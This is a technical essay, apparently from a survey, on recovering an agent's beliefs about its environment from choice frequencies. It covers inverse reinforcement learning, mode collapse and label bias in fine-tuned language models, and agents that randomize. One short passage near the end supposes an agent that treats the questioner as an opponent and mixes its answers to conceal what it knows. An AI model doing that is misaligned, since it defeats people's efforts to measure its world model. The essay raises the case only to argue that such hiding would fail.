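This requires many assumptions. The table lists the main ones beside what replaces them when an outsider asks either-or questions.

| An and colleagues assume | With either-or queries |
|---|---|
| The researcher knows the distribution of the shocks | The outsider must know or measure the response rule |
| The researcher knows the discount factor | The goals have no deadline, so only the chance of success counts |
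| Beliefs don't change over time | Every run starts afresh |
| Two options lead to sufficiently different expected next states | The two bets differ by design |
| The researcher knows the beliefs for one option in one state | The two bets' chances add up to 1 |

Under these assumptions, J possible states require 2J consecutive periods of data, or six for three states. If the researcher already knows all the beliefs about one option, J + 1 periods are enough. If the data include the final decision, the two requirements fall to 2J − 2 and J − 1, because that decision doesn't depend on beliefs about the future.

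People without a final date behave the same way in every period, so the researcher can't use changes in their behavior over time. For them, An and colleagues use an additional state variable, such as general economic conditions. Their method requires that people forecast this variable correctly, that it affects payoffs linearly, and that the researcher again knows the beliefs about one option.

Choice frequencies reveal only the differences between probabilities, so some beliefs have to be known in advance. Suppose the delivery robot faces one-step goals and the door opens on 35% of rings and 5% of lamp flashes. A softmax robot's choice frequencies reveal the gap of 30 percentage points, which a deterministic optimal robot's choices would not. But the frequencies would be the same if the chances were 65% and 35%. Someone who already knew the 5% could work out the 35%. An either-or query reveals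 the probabilities themselves without this prior knowledge.

An and colleagues applied their method to American survey data on whether married women work, with household income divided into low, medium and high. They estimated that the women overestimated both the chance of income rising from the low group and the chance of it falling from the high group. They calculated that with accurate expectations, women with low and medium incomes would work more and women with high incomes less. The result is plausible, but nobody observed the women's beliefs. If the assumed shock distribution or discount factor is wrong, part of what looks like a mistaken belief may be impatience or a preference for staying at home.

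Two other kinds of study reduce that risk by using outside information about beliefs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) surveys work on firms that misjudge their rivals. Good estimates of a firm's beliefs at two points, and a variable that affects one firm's payoffs but not the other's, are enough to recover the whole belief function and the payoffs. Applying this method revealed biased beliefs at Burger King, and assuming unbiased beliefs made competition look weaker than it was. The other approach is to ask people what they believe. *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (2014) used smokers' own estimates of their chances of survival. Compared with mortality data, these estimates depended less on health and smoking and more on age, race and parents' longevity.

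### Fitting an agent's believed dynamics

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem with fewer theorems and more simulation. They model the agent's policy as a softmax over the expected future reward of each action, which depends on the transition probabilities the agent believes in. They then adjust these believed probabilities to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

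*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that jointly estimates an agent's reward, its beliefs about the transitions and the real transitions. The likelihood of the data has one part for the observed transitions, which depends only on the real probabilities, and one for the agent's choices, which depends on its reward and beliefs. How often the agent takes each action therefore carries information even about transitions that nobody observed.

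Herman and colleagues tested their method in a grid world built from satellite images. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, so the agent had to choose between long safe paths and short risky ones. The method recovered these transition probabilities more accurately than counting the observed transitions did, particularly when there were few demonstrations. But the agent in these tests knew the true probabilities and chose by the same softmax rule that the method assumes. The tests therefore show that choice frequencies add information when the rule is right, but not whether the method can find a mistaken belief.

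Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study mistaken beliefs in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They fix the rewards, as the either-or procedure does, and fit only the believed transitions. Data from one task aren't enough, because if the agent is always trying to reach the same target, the best-fitting belief may be that every action leads straight there. Their remedies are to collect choices on several tasks, which a single set of beliefs must explain, and to assume that the beliefs don't differ too much from reality. When the rewards were unknown, they found that learning the correct beliefs was usually too difficult in practice. In their comparison, a version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than fitting the beliefs from known rewards first.

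In one simulation, a user moved around a 7 × 7 grid with four keys whose meanings the experimenters had scrambled. The user planned almost perfectly given its wrong beliefs about the keys. Each of the 49 squares was the target of one task, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. The method inferred the user's beliefs more accurately when there were more tasks, and when the keys were scrambled the same way everywhere rather than differently from square to square. In another simulation, the user believed that a sliding object had no inertia, and the method recovered that belief.

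Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The fitted model of their beliefs was the same game at a slower speed. The researchers used this model to guess where a player meant to go with each key press, then chose the action that would go there in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84.

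The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence about beliefs. The help cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is easier for anyone to land, including a player who knows exactly how fast it falls. A player with slow reactions could produce the same data as a player who expects a slow game. The fitted model was also very simple. It was chosen from 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, and only the game speed made much difference. Reddy and colleagues never fitted more than seven parameters for continuous tasks like this one, and they expected larger models to need better constraints. A full table of 2,000 transition probabilities has far more parameters, although either-or queries can be used to estimate them one at a time.

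### Can anyone separate beliefs from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the slow-reactions problem is general. They call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour the planner. Even if an observer knows the environment and the person's behaviour completely, any goal is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn that goal into exactly those actions. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help.

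Preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right one either. For any behaviour, some explanations are about as simple as possible and plainly absurd. One is that the person has no goals and just acts that way. Another is that the person's only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what they do. Reversing both the planner and the goal of a sensible explanation gives one that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite of what we thought and is consistently bad at getting it. To choose among these explanations, the observer needs normative assumptions, which no observation of behaviour can supply.

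Their setting has a known world and unknown goals, but the reversal works for beliefs too. The robot that rings first in 73% of runs may think the door stays shut with probability 0.62 and tend to choose the bet it considers better. Or it may think the door opens with probability 0.62 and tend, just as strongly, to choose the bet it considers worse. Both explanations fit its choices in every one-trial query about the door.

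*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification, a small difference between the assumed response rule and the true one, can cause very large errors in an inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), however, finds that the softmax model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, in the sense that the inferred reward still has the same best policies, while a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to observers who are wrong about the environment. These results are about rewards, but for an either-or query they suggest that conclusions about which bet is better should be less sensitive to a wrong rule than conclusions about how much better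 it is.

Errors in a frequency reading would be largest for lopsided choices, because that is where F is most sensitive to q under the softmax formula. With β = 4, raising q from 0.50 to 0.52 raises F by 0.01, while raising q from 0.95 to 0.97 raises F from 0.87 to 0.93. No F fits a q above 0.982. Lopsided choices are also the ones that suit the majority reading best.

### Known goals, anchor queries and held-out tests

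The outsider has advantages that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. The outsider chooses the goal and so doesn't have to infer it. A language model might still pursue something else, but then its success rate should drop, which the outsider can measure. The outsider can also make up as many queries as needed, including queries whose chances are known to everyone. For these queries, the response rule is a curve of q against F. The outsider can plot it by offering bets on coins and dice at F = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on, without assuming softmax or any other formula. These bets would also reveal a robot that preferred worse bets, or a matching robot.

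A held-out test checks a fitted rule on queries that were not used to fit it, and it can expose a wrong rule without any coins. Given q = 0.73 on the one-trial query, F is 0.62 under the softmax rule with β = 4 and 0.73 under the matching rule. The outsider can then offer "no openings in 2 rings" against "at least one". The chance of no openings is F², so the softmax rule predicts that the robot will ring first in 29% of runs, while the matching rule predicts 53%. A hundred runs are enough to tell the two rules apart.

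Now suppose the robot does match probabilities, but an outsider wrongly assumes softmax and fits β and p to these two queries. The fit gives β = 2.2 and p = 0.272. The true p is 0.270, so assuming the wrong rule barely affects the estimate. A further query, "at most 1 opening in 2 rings", still reveals the error. The fitted softmax rule predicts that the robot will ring first in 87% of runs, but the robot does so in 93%, a clear difference over 400 runs.

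The estimate changes little under a different choice rule because one of the two queries was nearly a tie. Any rule that treats the bets alike must give q = 0.5 at F = 0.5, so the point where the frequency crosses one half doesn't depend on the rule. The frequencies on either side only help locate that point more precisely.

The same method improves the 20-trial procedure. With p = 0.35, the crossing lies between k = 6 and k = 7, and the majority reading can't locate it more precisely. An outsider who has the frequencies can draw a straight line between the two log-odds and find where it crosses zero. The formula (k + ⅔)/(n + ⅓) closely approximates the value of p at which "at most k" is an even bet, and it also works when k isn't a whole number. The table applies it to three robots, including one that has no fixed response rule. In each run, that robot draws a new estimate of p, with mean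 0.35 and standard deviation 0.05, and always takes the better bet according to that estimate.

| Robot | Rings first at k = 6 | Rings first at k = 7 | Crossing | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 4 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 6.45 | 0.350 |
| Matching | 0.42 | 0.60 | 6.45 | 0.350 |
| New estimate in every run | 0.33 | 0.71 | 6.45 | 0.350 |

With 400 runs at each of the two values of k, the standard error is between 0.002 and 0.005. The midpoint estimate from the majority reading is 0.325 for all three robots, and more runs don't improve it.

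The robot with changing estimates is a realistic picture of a language model that reasons before it answers, since different chains of reasoning can arrive at different odds. It is also the hardest case for anchor queries. On the 20-trial queries it looks like a softmax robot with β = 4, but on the one-trial query it rings first in 99.9% of runs, compared with 77% for the softmax robot. It makes no mistakes on bets about coins, because it has no doubt about a coin, so an outsider who measured the response curve with coins and applied it to the door would be badly misled. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) proves from axioms about choice that random choices can reveal the whole range of an agent's changing beliefs and tastes. For this robot, the share of runs in which it rings first at each k shows how often its estimate falls below the corresponding value of p.

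So part of Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still holds. Anchor queries show how the agent treats coins, and the outsider has to assume that it treats doors the same way. Held-out queries about the door can test this, but a strange enough planner could pass any finite number of tests. The crossing requires the weakest assumption, that the agent has no leaning either way when its two bets are equally good. A robot that likes ringing regardless of the bet violates even this assumption. If the liking adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the softmax robot's estimate falls from 0.350 to 0.333 and the matching robot's to 0.317. The outsider can cancel a constant leaning by asking every query twice, with the roles of ringing and flashing swapped, and averaging the log-odds of "at most k".

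Interpolation also needs frequencies strictly between 0 and 1. If the robot flashes first in all 400 runs at k = 6 and rings first in all 400 at k = 7, the outsider can't interpolate between them and is limited to the grid's steps of 0.05.

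## What does mode collapse do to the inferred model?

Language models tuned to be assistants can choose the same one or few answers in almost every run, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. According to *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make sampling more varied, repeated samples from a collapsed model revisit the same solutions, so rarer and better ones become harder to find.

The effect of mode collapse on the inferred world model depends on which answer the outputs concentrate on. If they concentrate on the bet that the model judges to be better, the outsider needs fewer runs. If they concentrate on one label or position regardless of the question, the outsider may record p = 0 for every transition.

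### How much variety fine-tuning removes

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more probable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through these stages in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a copy after every stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning.

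The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished instruction-following model kept 34%. Nearly all of the reasoning model's loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which used answers from only two other models. The instruction-following model was trained on more varied sources and lost more of its diversity during preference tuning. Both models still used varied vocabulary but expressed much the same ideas.

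Some of this loss is an improvement, since a model that stops making mistakes also varies less. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. About 60% remained on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

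Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings. In earlier work, Kirk and Mediratta reported that RLHF models gave less varied outputs than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, sampling 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers.

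Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than first appeared. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

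Neither side tested two-way bets. Their results suggest that a model answering either-or queries would collapse, but they don't show how lopsided its choices would be.

### How training turns small preferences into large ones

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the problem to the training objective. Many methods maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If R(y) is the reward for answer y and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy gives y a probability proportional to

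P_start(y) × exp(R(y)/λ).

For two answers, training therefore adds the reward gap divided by λ to their log-odds. With λ = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 adds 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the reward consistently favours the better bet, the model chooses it more consistently. If raters slightly prefer whichever option comes first, the model develops a strong position bias. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, so this kind of training doesn't remove the base model's label preferences.

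*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the collapse by itself and that the penalty only counteracts it. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the collapse to the data, because people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. These explanations are compatible, since the data can create a small reward gap that maximizing average reward then magnifies.

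The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training may stop well short of that. Karouzos and colleagues also studied Olmo models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no penalty. These should have collapsed most, but they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. They also solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished reasoning model. Training had probably not gone far enough to concentrate their answers.

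### Collapse onto the better bet

The softmax chooser picks "at most k" with log-odds β(2F − 1), where F is that bet's chance of success. Suppose training raises β from 4 to 40. With p = 0.35 and n = 20, the robot then rings first in 0.13% of runs at k = 6 and in 99.97% at k = 7. The robot is almost deterministic, so one run per query nearly always shows its preference.

This means the majority reading needs far fewer runs. By the sampling formula used earlier, seven thresholds need about 1,700 runs when the agent's margin over 50% is 0.1, and fewer than 80 when the margin is 0.49. The doubling of the failure rate also nearly disappears, as it does whenever choices are lopsided.

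The frequency reading is also less informative, for the same reason. In 400 runs at k = 6, the outsider would expect 0.5 exceptions on average, too few to show how close the bets were. A longer goal restores the signal because the chances differ less between neighbouring thresholds. At n = 100, the same robot rings first in 4.7% of runs at k = 34 and 97.5% at k = 35, so the outsider can interpolate again, provided that the robot is competent at a goal depth of 201.

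An outsider may also have to discard a response curve from before fine-tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that base models often give well-calibrated probabilities (answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time) and that RLHF can skew them towards the more likely answers.

Agreement among runs also does not make the model's judgement correct. A collapsed reasoning model may follow the same flawed argument every time, and the procedure will then return the flawed odds. In the Olmo experiments, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on the school mathematics problems by 24 points. It raised the reasoning model's score by 0.4 points, because that model's 16 answers were nearly identical. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the most common answer was right less often than a single greedy answer.

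### Collapse onto a label

Now suppose that the prompt offers two options, A and B, where A always means ringing first and betting on "at most k". The model has a pull towards A that adds a constant c to its log-odds, whatever the question. The log-odds of ringing first become

β(2F − 1) + c,

which is zero when

F = ½ − c/(2β).

With β = 4 and c = 1, the switch moves from F = 0.5 to F = 0.375. For p = 0.35 and n = 100, F passes 0.375 about 1.5 openings before it passes 0.5, so the estimate falls by about 0.015, from 0.350 to 0.335. A majority reading without interpolation moves only in whole steps, and here it drops by two steps, from 0.345 to 0.325.

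The shift is small because F changes quickly with k near the middle of the distribution. It is generally close to the number of standard deviations between the two values of F, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the number of trials halves it. The shift grows smoothly with c only up to a point.

| Pull towards A (c) | F at the switch | Estimate of p (true value 0.35) | Highest failure rate on any threshold query |
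|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.335 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.318 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.296 | 0.49 |
| 3.9 | 0.0125 | 0.246 | 0.62 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 0.88 |

Once c reaches β, the model never prefers B when F is above zero. It leans towards A even at k = 0, where A is the bet that the door will never open in 100 rings. The first k at which it rings is therefore 0, so the estimate is 0 whether the door opens on 1% or 99% of rings. If A had stood for the other bet, the estimate would have been 1.

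At c = 4, the model picks A in about half of runs when k is low. At c = 6, it picks A in 88% of runs at k = 0 and in more than 99.99% at k = 100. Its answers still depend slightly on the question, but the majority reading discards that dependence.

The last column shows that a harmful label bias makes the agent visibly incompetent. The guarantee Cifuentes proved requires a failure rate below one half, which excludes this agent once c is much above 3. But the outsider has to measure the failure rate on the same kind of query, because the agent would score very well on a test where A was always the right answer.

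### Label and position bias in recent models

The most direct measurements come from multiple-choice exams. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took a standard set of about 14,000 four-option questions and moved the correct answer to A for every question, then to B, C and D. A model unaffected by position would score the same each time. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, in English, at temperature 0 and with extended reasoning off.

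| Model | Answering at once | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Larger models are generally less biased, but not reliably. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and a different set with written-out reasoning raised GPT-5.2's to 8.1. The gap also varies with language. Even when reasoning step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had one of 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position bias, but they tested extended reasoning on the exam questions only in the two DeepSeek models.

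*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports less encouragingly that asking for step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate the bias. It also describes researchers as divided over whether models favour a letter or a place in the list. Removing the letters may not help. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied where models put the correct answer when they write exam questions. LLaMA models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and almost all of them neglected D. Without letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often.

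Exam averages probably understate the problem for either-or queries, because most exam questions aren't close calls. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks with the options in rotated order, and found that the questions whose answers changed were mostly those on which the model's two leading options were nearly tied. Similarly, swapping the labels for the chooser with c = 1 changes its majority answer only when F is between 0.375 and 0.625, which happens at three of the 101 thresholds. A benchmark of all 101 would show an answer change on 3% of questions, but those three determine the estimate.

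Ok and colleagues also prove that a common bias score, which measures how unevenly a model picks the different letters, is the product of two quantities. The first is the share of questions whose answer changes with the order of the options, and the second is how strongly those changing answers favour particular letters. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in both quantities. For threshold queries, the share of changing answers is more informative because it measures how wide a band of k the bias affects.

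### Swapping the labels

The outsider can remove a constant bias towards a label in the same way as a preference for ringing, by asking every query twice with the roles swapped and averaging the log-odds. In the second version, A means flashing first, so the log-odds of "at most k" change from β(2F − 1) + c to β(2F − 1) − c, and the average is β(2F − 1).

Averaging the two frequencies is simpler but loses information. Take c = 3 and a bet with F = 0.6. The model picks it in 97.8% of runs under one labelling and 10.0% under the other, for an average of 53.9%. Converting that average to F with the softmax rule gives 0.52, while averaging the log-odds gives the correct 0.60. Both methods locate the switch correctly, because at F = 0.5 the two frequencies average exactly 50%. Averaging frequencies is therefore enough to find the switch, but an outsider who also wants to know how far apart the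 bets are needs to average log-odds.

Multiplying an option's probabilities under the two orders and picking the option with the larger product is equivalent to averaging log-odds. Ok and colleagues compared this method with dividing out an estimate of each letter's general popularity. For longer lists, they multiplied the probabilities from the original and reversed orders. Both methods roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's position on accuracy. Multiplying also removed about a third of the cases in which the answer changed with the order, while dividing removed almost none. In some of the cases that multiplying removed, the answer was now the same wrong option under both orders, so an answer that doesn't change with the order is not necessarily correct.

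A strong pull also means that swapping requires many more runs. Near the switch with c = 6, the model picks the less favoured label in about one run in 400. The outsider has a 37% chance of never seeing that label in 400 runs, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. The outsider needs about 100 times as many runs to get an estimate as precise as with an unbiased model. If the interface returns log-probabilities for a one-token answer, the outsider needs only one request under each labelling.

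Swapping cancels a bias only if it is equally strong in both versions. If the letters and the order both matter, the outsider needs all four combinations of letter and order. A preference for the bet itself survives every combination, because it moves with the bet. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately produced this kind of collapse by fine-tuning three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, on questions with two answers. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite side. Dierking et al. averaged each answer's probability over both orders, so a label preference can't explain the result.

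In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. A delivery model that training had biased towards optimism might similarly bet on "more than k" at every k, and the estimate would be 1 both before and after swapping the labels.

The outsider should therefore reject any series of queries in which the answer never changes, rather than average over it. For a model that always says A, one labelling gives an estimate of 0 and the other gives 1, and their average of 0.5 looks plausible. The series should include the two sure bets from the binary search, at k = −1 and k = n. The better bet changes between them, so no competent agent gives the same answer throughout. These two queries also keep genuine estimates near 0 from being rejected, because if the door almost never opens, a good model backs "at most 0" under both labellings but still rejects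 the impossible bet at k = −1.

### What a higher temperature restores

For a one-token answer, temperature divides the whole log-odds, so the chooser becomes

(β(2F − 1) + c)/T.

With β = 40 and no label bias, a chooser sampled at T = 10 has exactly the same choice frequencies as the β = 4 chooser at T = 1. Raising the temperature therefore undoes the collapse onto the better bet, so the frequency reading works again. This is possible because training made the choices sharper without erasing the difference between the bets.

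Raising the temperature doesn't undo label bias. The numerator is zero at the same F for every T, so the switch stays in the wrong place, and a model with c above β prefers A at any temperature. But label swapping needs fewer samples at a higher temperature, because the less likely label appears more often. With c = 6, raising T from 1 to 2 reduces the number of samples needed from about 100 times that of an unbiased model to about 22 times. If training has removed the effect of the bets, so that β = 0, the frequencies are the same at every k and no temperature or amount of sampling will recover p.

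Changing the sampling settings recovers much less variety when the model writes at length. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test at temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that sampling choices alone can't restore the lost variety. They also switched off the reasoning step in their models, which lowered accuracy on mathematics and programming by 18 to 32% and left the answers as uniform as before.

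Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that the temperature test is very informative, since they find no good evidence that min-p increases variety. In their own experiments with 15 models, rewording a request for metaphors reliably made the answers less similar but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model to state several answers with their probabilities, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this about as good as or worse than asking for a list of all the answers. Someone extracting a world model would also have to remeasure the failure rate and label bias for each new prompt.

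## What if the agent randomizes on purpose?

The random choices discussed so far came from slips, sampling software, or estimates that change between runs. An agent can also randomize to achieve its goals, and its choice frequencies may then reflect something other than the odds in its environment.

A delivery robot gains nothing by randomizing if it knows the odds, remembers what it has done and has no opponent. It could make all its random choices before setting out, so any random policy amounts to picking a fixed plan at random. The policy's chance of success is the average over those plans, so at least one of them does as well or better. This holds even if the robot can't see everything around it.

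On the either-or queries, randomizing lowers the agent's chance of success unless the two options are exactly tied, as they are when k = 10, p = ½ and n = 21. At a tie, the agent does equally well however often it picks each option, so the frequency the outsider sees reflects the agent's habits and not the door.

### When two places look the same

Cifuentes gives an example in which randomizing does help. An agent starts in the first of three places and must take action a there and action b in the second to reach the third. The first two places look identical. A deterministic agent that acts only on what it currently sees must take the same action in both, so it never arrives. An agent that picks a or b at random arrives with probability 1. If a wrong action leaves it where it is, the trip takes four moves on average.

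The coin makes up for the agent's missing memory. An agent that remembered its last action could also reach the goal by alternating between a and b. The theorems allow policies that depend on the whole history, so the agents they cover never strictly need a coin.

Cifuentes's Theorem 3 extends the error bound for stochastic agents to environments that the agent can only partly observe. In the original proof, the robot returns to the closed door after every ring, but a robot that can't recognise the door may be unable to do this. The new proof uses a policy that ignores observations and, after the opening move, picks every action at random with equal probability.

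This policy is optimal. The robot can get from any state to any other, so random moves will eventually make it ring at the closed door as many times as the goal requires. Each of those rings opens the door with probability p, whatever the robot did in between, so the number of openings follows the same binomial distribution as before. No policy can change p, so no policy can do better.

Even if every place looks the same to a robot, the outsider can recover p from its opening moves if it fails on these goals less than half the time. Everything the robot does afterwards is random. Cifuentes observes that the robot only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed when it moves at random.

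Cifuentes gives two caveats to this result. First, the goals refer to real states, so a robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. A blind robot would have to learn p from something other than its own senses, such as a success signal, so a low failure rate is a strong assumption. Second, if the goals referred to observations instead, a robot that always observes the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover in that setting.

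A faulty camera could fall between the two extremes. Suppose it reports "open" on 90% of the rings that open the door and on 20% of those that don't. With p = 0.35, it reports "open" after 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 44.5% of rings. From goals about the reports, the outsider would recover 0.445, the chance of an "open" report. Someone who knew the camera's two error rates could then calculate p, unless the camera reported "open" equally often whether or not the door opened.

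The other caveat is that moving at random is optimal only because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If each trial took ten correct actions in a row, with three actions to choose from and every mistake sending the robot back to the depot, the random policy would need about 89,000 actions per trial. A deadline could also bias the estimate for a robot that sees perfectly well. If the robot lost time after every opening, perhaps talking to the customer, bets that need many openings would be harder to finish in time. A sensible robot would switch to "at most k" too early, and the outsider would underestimate p.

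### Playing against an opponent

Randomizing can be the best choice when someone else is trying to predict the agent. Suppose the customer's house has a front and a back door, and a thief waits at one of them. The customer answers the front door with probability 0.35 and the back door with probability 0.70. If the robot and the thief pick the same door, the thief takes the parcel and gains 2 at the front or 1 at the back, where it is harder to get away. Each cell of the table gives the robot's chance of delivering, then the thief's gain.

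| | Thief at the front | Thief at the back |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to the front | 0, 2 | 0.35, 0 |
| Robot goes to the back | 0.70, 0 | 0, 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium here, because the thief wants to match the robot's door and the robot wants to avoid the thief. So both must randomize, and a player randomizes only when its two options are equally good.

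If the robot goes to the front with frequency x, the thief expects to gain 2x at the front and 1 − x at the back. These are equal when x = 1/3. If the thief waits at the front with frequency y, the robot succeeds with probability 0.35(1 − y) at the front and 0.70y at the back. These are equal when y = 1/3.

How often the robot goes to the front door depends only on what the parcel is worth to the thief. If the customer starts answering the front door with probability 0.70, the same as at the other door, the robot still goes there a third of the time, while the thief's frequency rises from 1/3 to 1/2. An outsider would have to watch the thief to learn about the doors, and could learn only the ratio of the two probabilities, because doors with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20 would give the same frequency as doors with 0.35 and 0.70.

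The result is even more misleading if the thief cares only about stopping deliveries. The thief's payoffs are then the robot's with the sign reversed, and in equilibrium the robot goes to the front door 2/3 of the time, even though the customer answers it half as often as the other door. From a majority reading, one would wrongly conclude that the customer answers the front door more often.

Varied play doesn't prove that players are randomizing on purpose. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) models players who always choose the best action given their beliefs about the opponent, but whose beliefs vary at random. In several classes of games, this model makes similar predictions to one in which the players' actions are random instead.

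The either-or queries involve no opponent, so equilibrium mixing should matter only if the agent sees the outsider as one. Even then, to hide p completely, the agent would have to choose the same way whatever p is. Like the robot that chose between plans for two worlds, it would then fail at least half the time in some world.

### An agent that is still learning

An agent that doesn't know the odds may vary its choices to learn them. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to do this. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the unknown odds, draws one value from it, acts as if that value were correct, and updates the distribution after seeing the result. It tries a doubtful option often at first and less often as evidence against it builds up. Randomizing isn't strictly necessary here either, but the best deterministic plan for learning is often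 hard to compute.

Suppose the robot can use an old bell that works exactly half the time or a new one that works at an unknown rate. If the robot began with no opinion about the new bell and the bell worked in its only test, the robot's belief about that rate is the distribution Beta(2,1). If the bell instead worked in 19 of 28 tests, the belief is Beta(20,10). The mean is 0.67 in both cases, so a robot that went by the mean would always choose the new bell. A Thompson-sampling robot draws a value from its belief and chooses the new bell if the value is above 0.5, which happens in 75% of runs under Beta(2,1) and about 97% under Beta(20,10).

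A single frequency therefore depends on both how good the robot thinks the bell is and how sure it is. An outsider who assumed a softmax response rule with β = 8 would put the new bell's chance at 0.64 for the first robot and 0.93 for the other. An outsider can separate the two quantities by changing the known option.

| Chance of the known option | Picks the new bell, Beta(2,1) | Picks the new bell, Beta(20,10) |
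|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Each frequency is the share of the robot's belief that lies above the known chance, so the differences between rows show how the belief is spread out. The better-informed robot puts 43% of its belief between 0.6 and 0.7, and the other puts 13% there. The frequency crosses one half at the median of the belief, which is 0.71 for Beta(2,1) and 0.67 for Beta(20,10).

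All of this requires the robot's belief to stay the same while the outsider asks. If the robot kept learning during 400 runs, the resulting frequency would not describe any single state of belief. Language models avoid this problem if every run starts a new conversation.

### People who choose differently each time

People also vary their choices when nothing has changed. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017), participants answered the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier research. Others came one after another, and the researchers told participants in advance that the questions would repeat. A large majority varied their answers in both conditions.

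The usual explanations fit the back-to-back repetitions poorly. A person's tastes are unlikely to change within seconds, and forgetting can't explain the variation. In a 2015 working paper on the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva reported that people who varied their answers in one condition also tended to do so in the other. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation and found that neither difficulty nor mental load explained it. Their participants randomized more systematically when salient features, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, favored different options.

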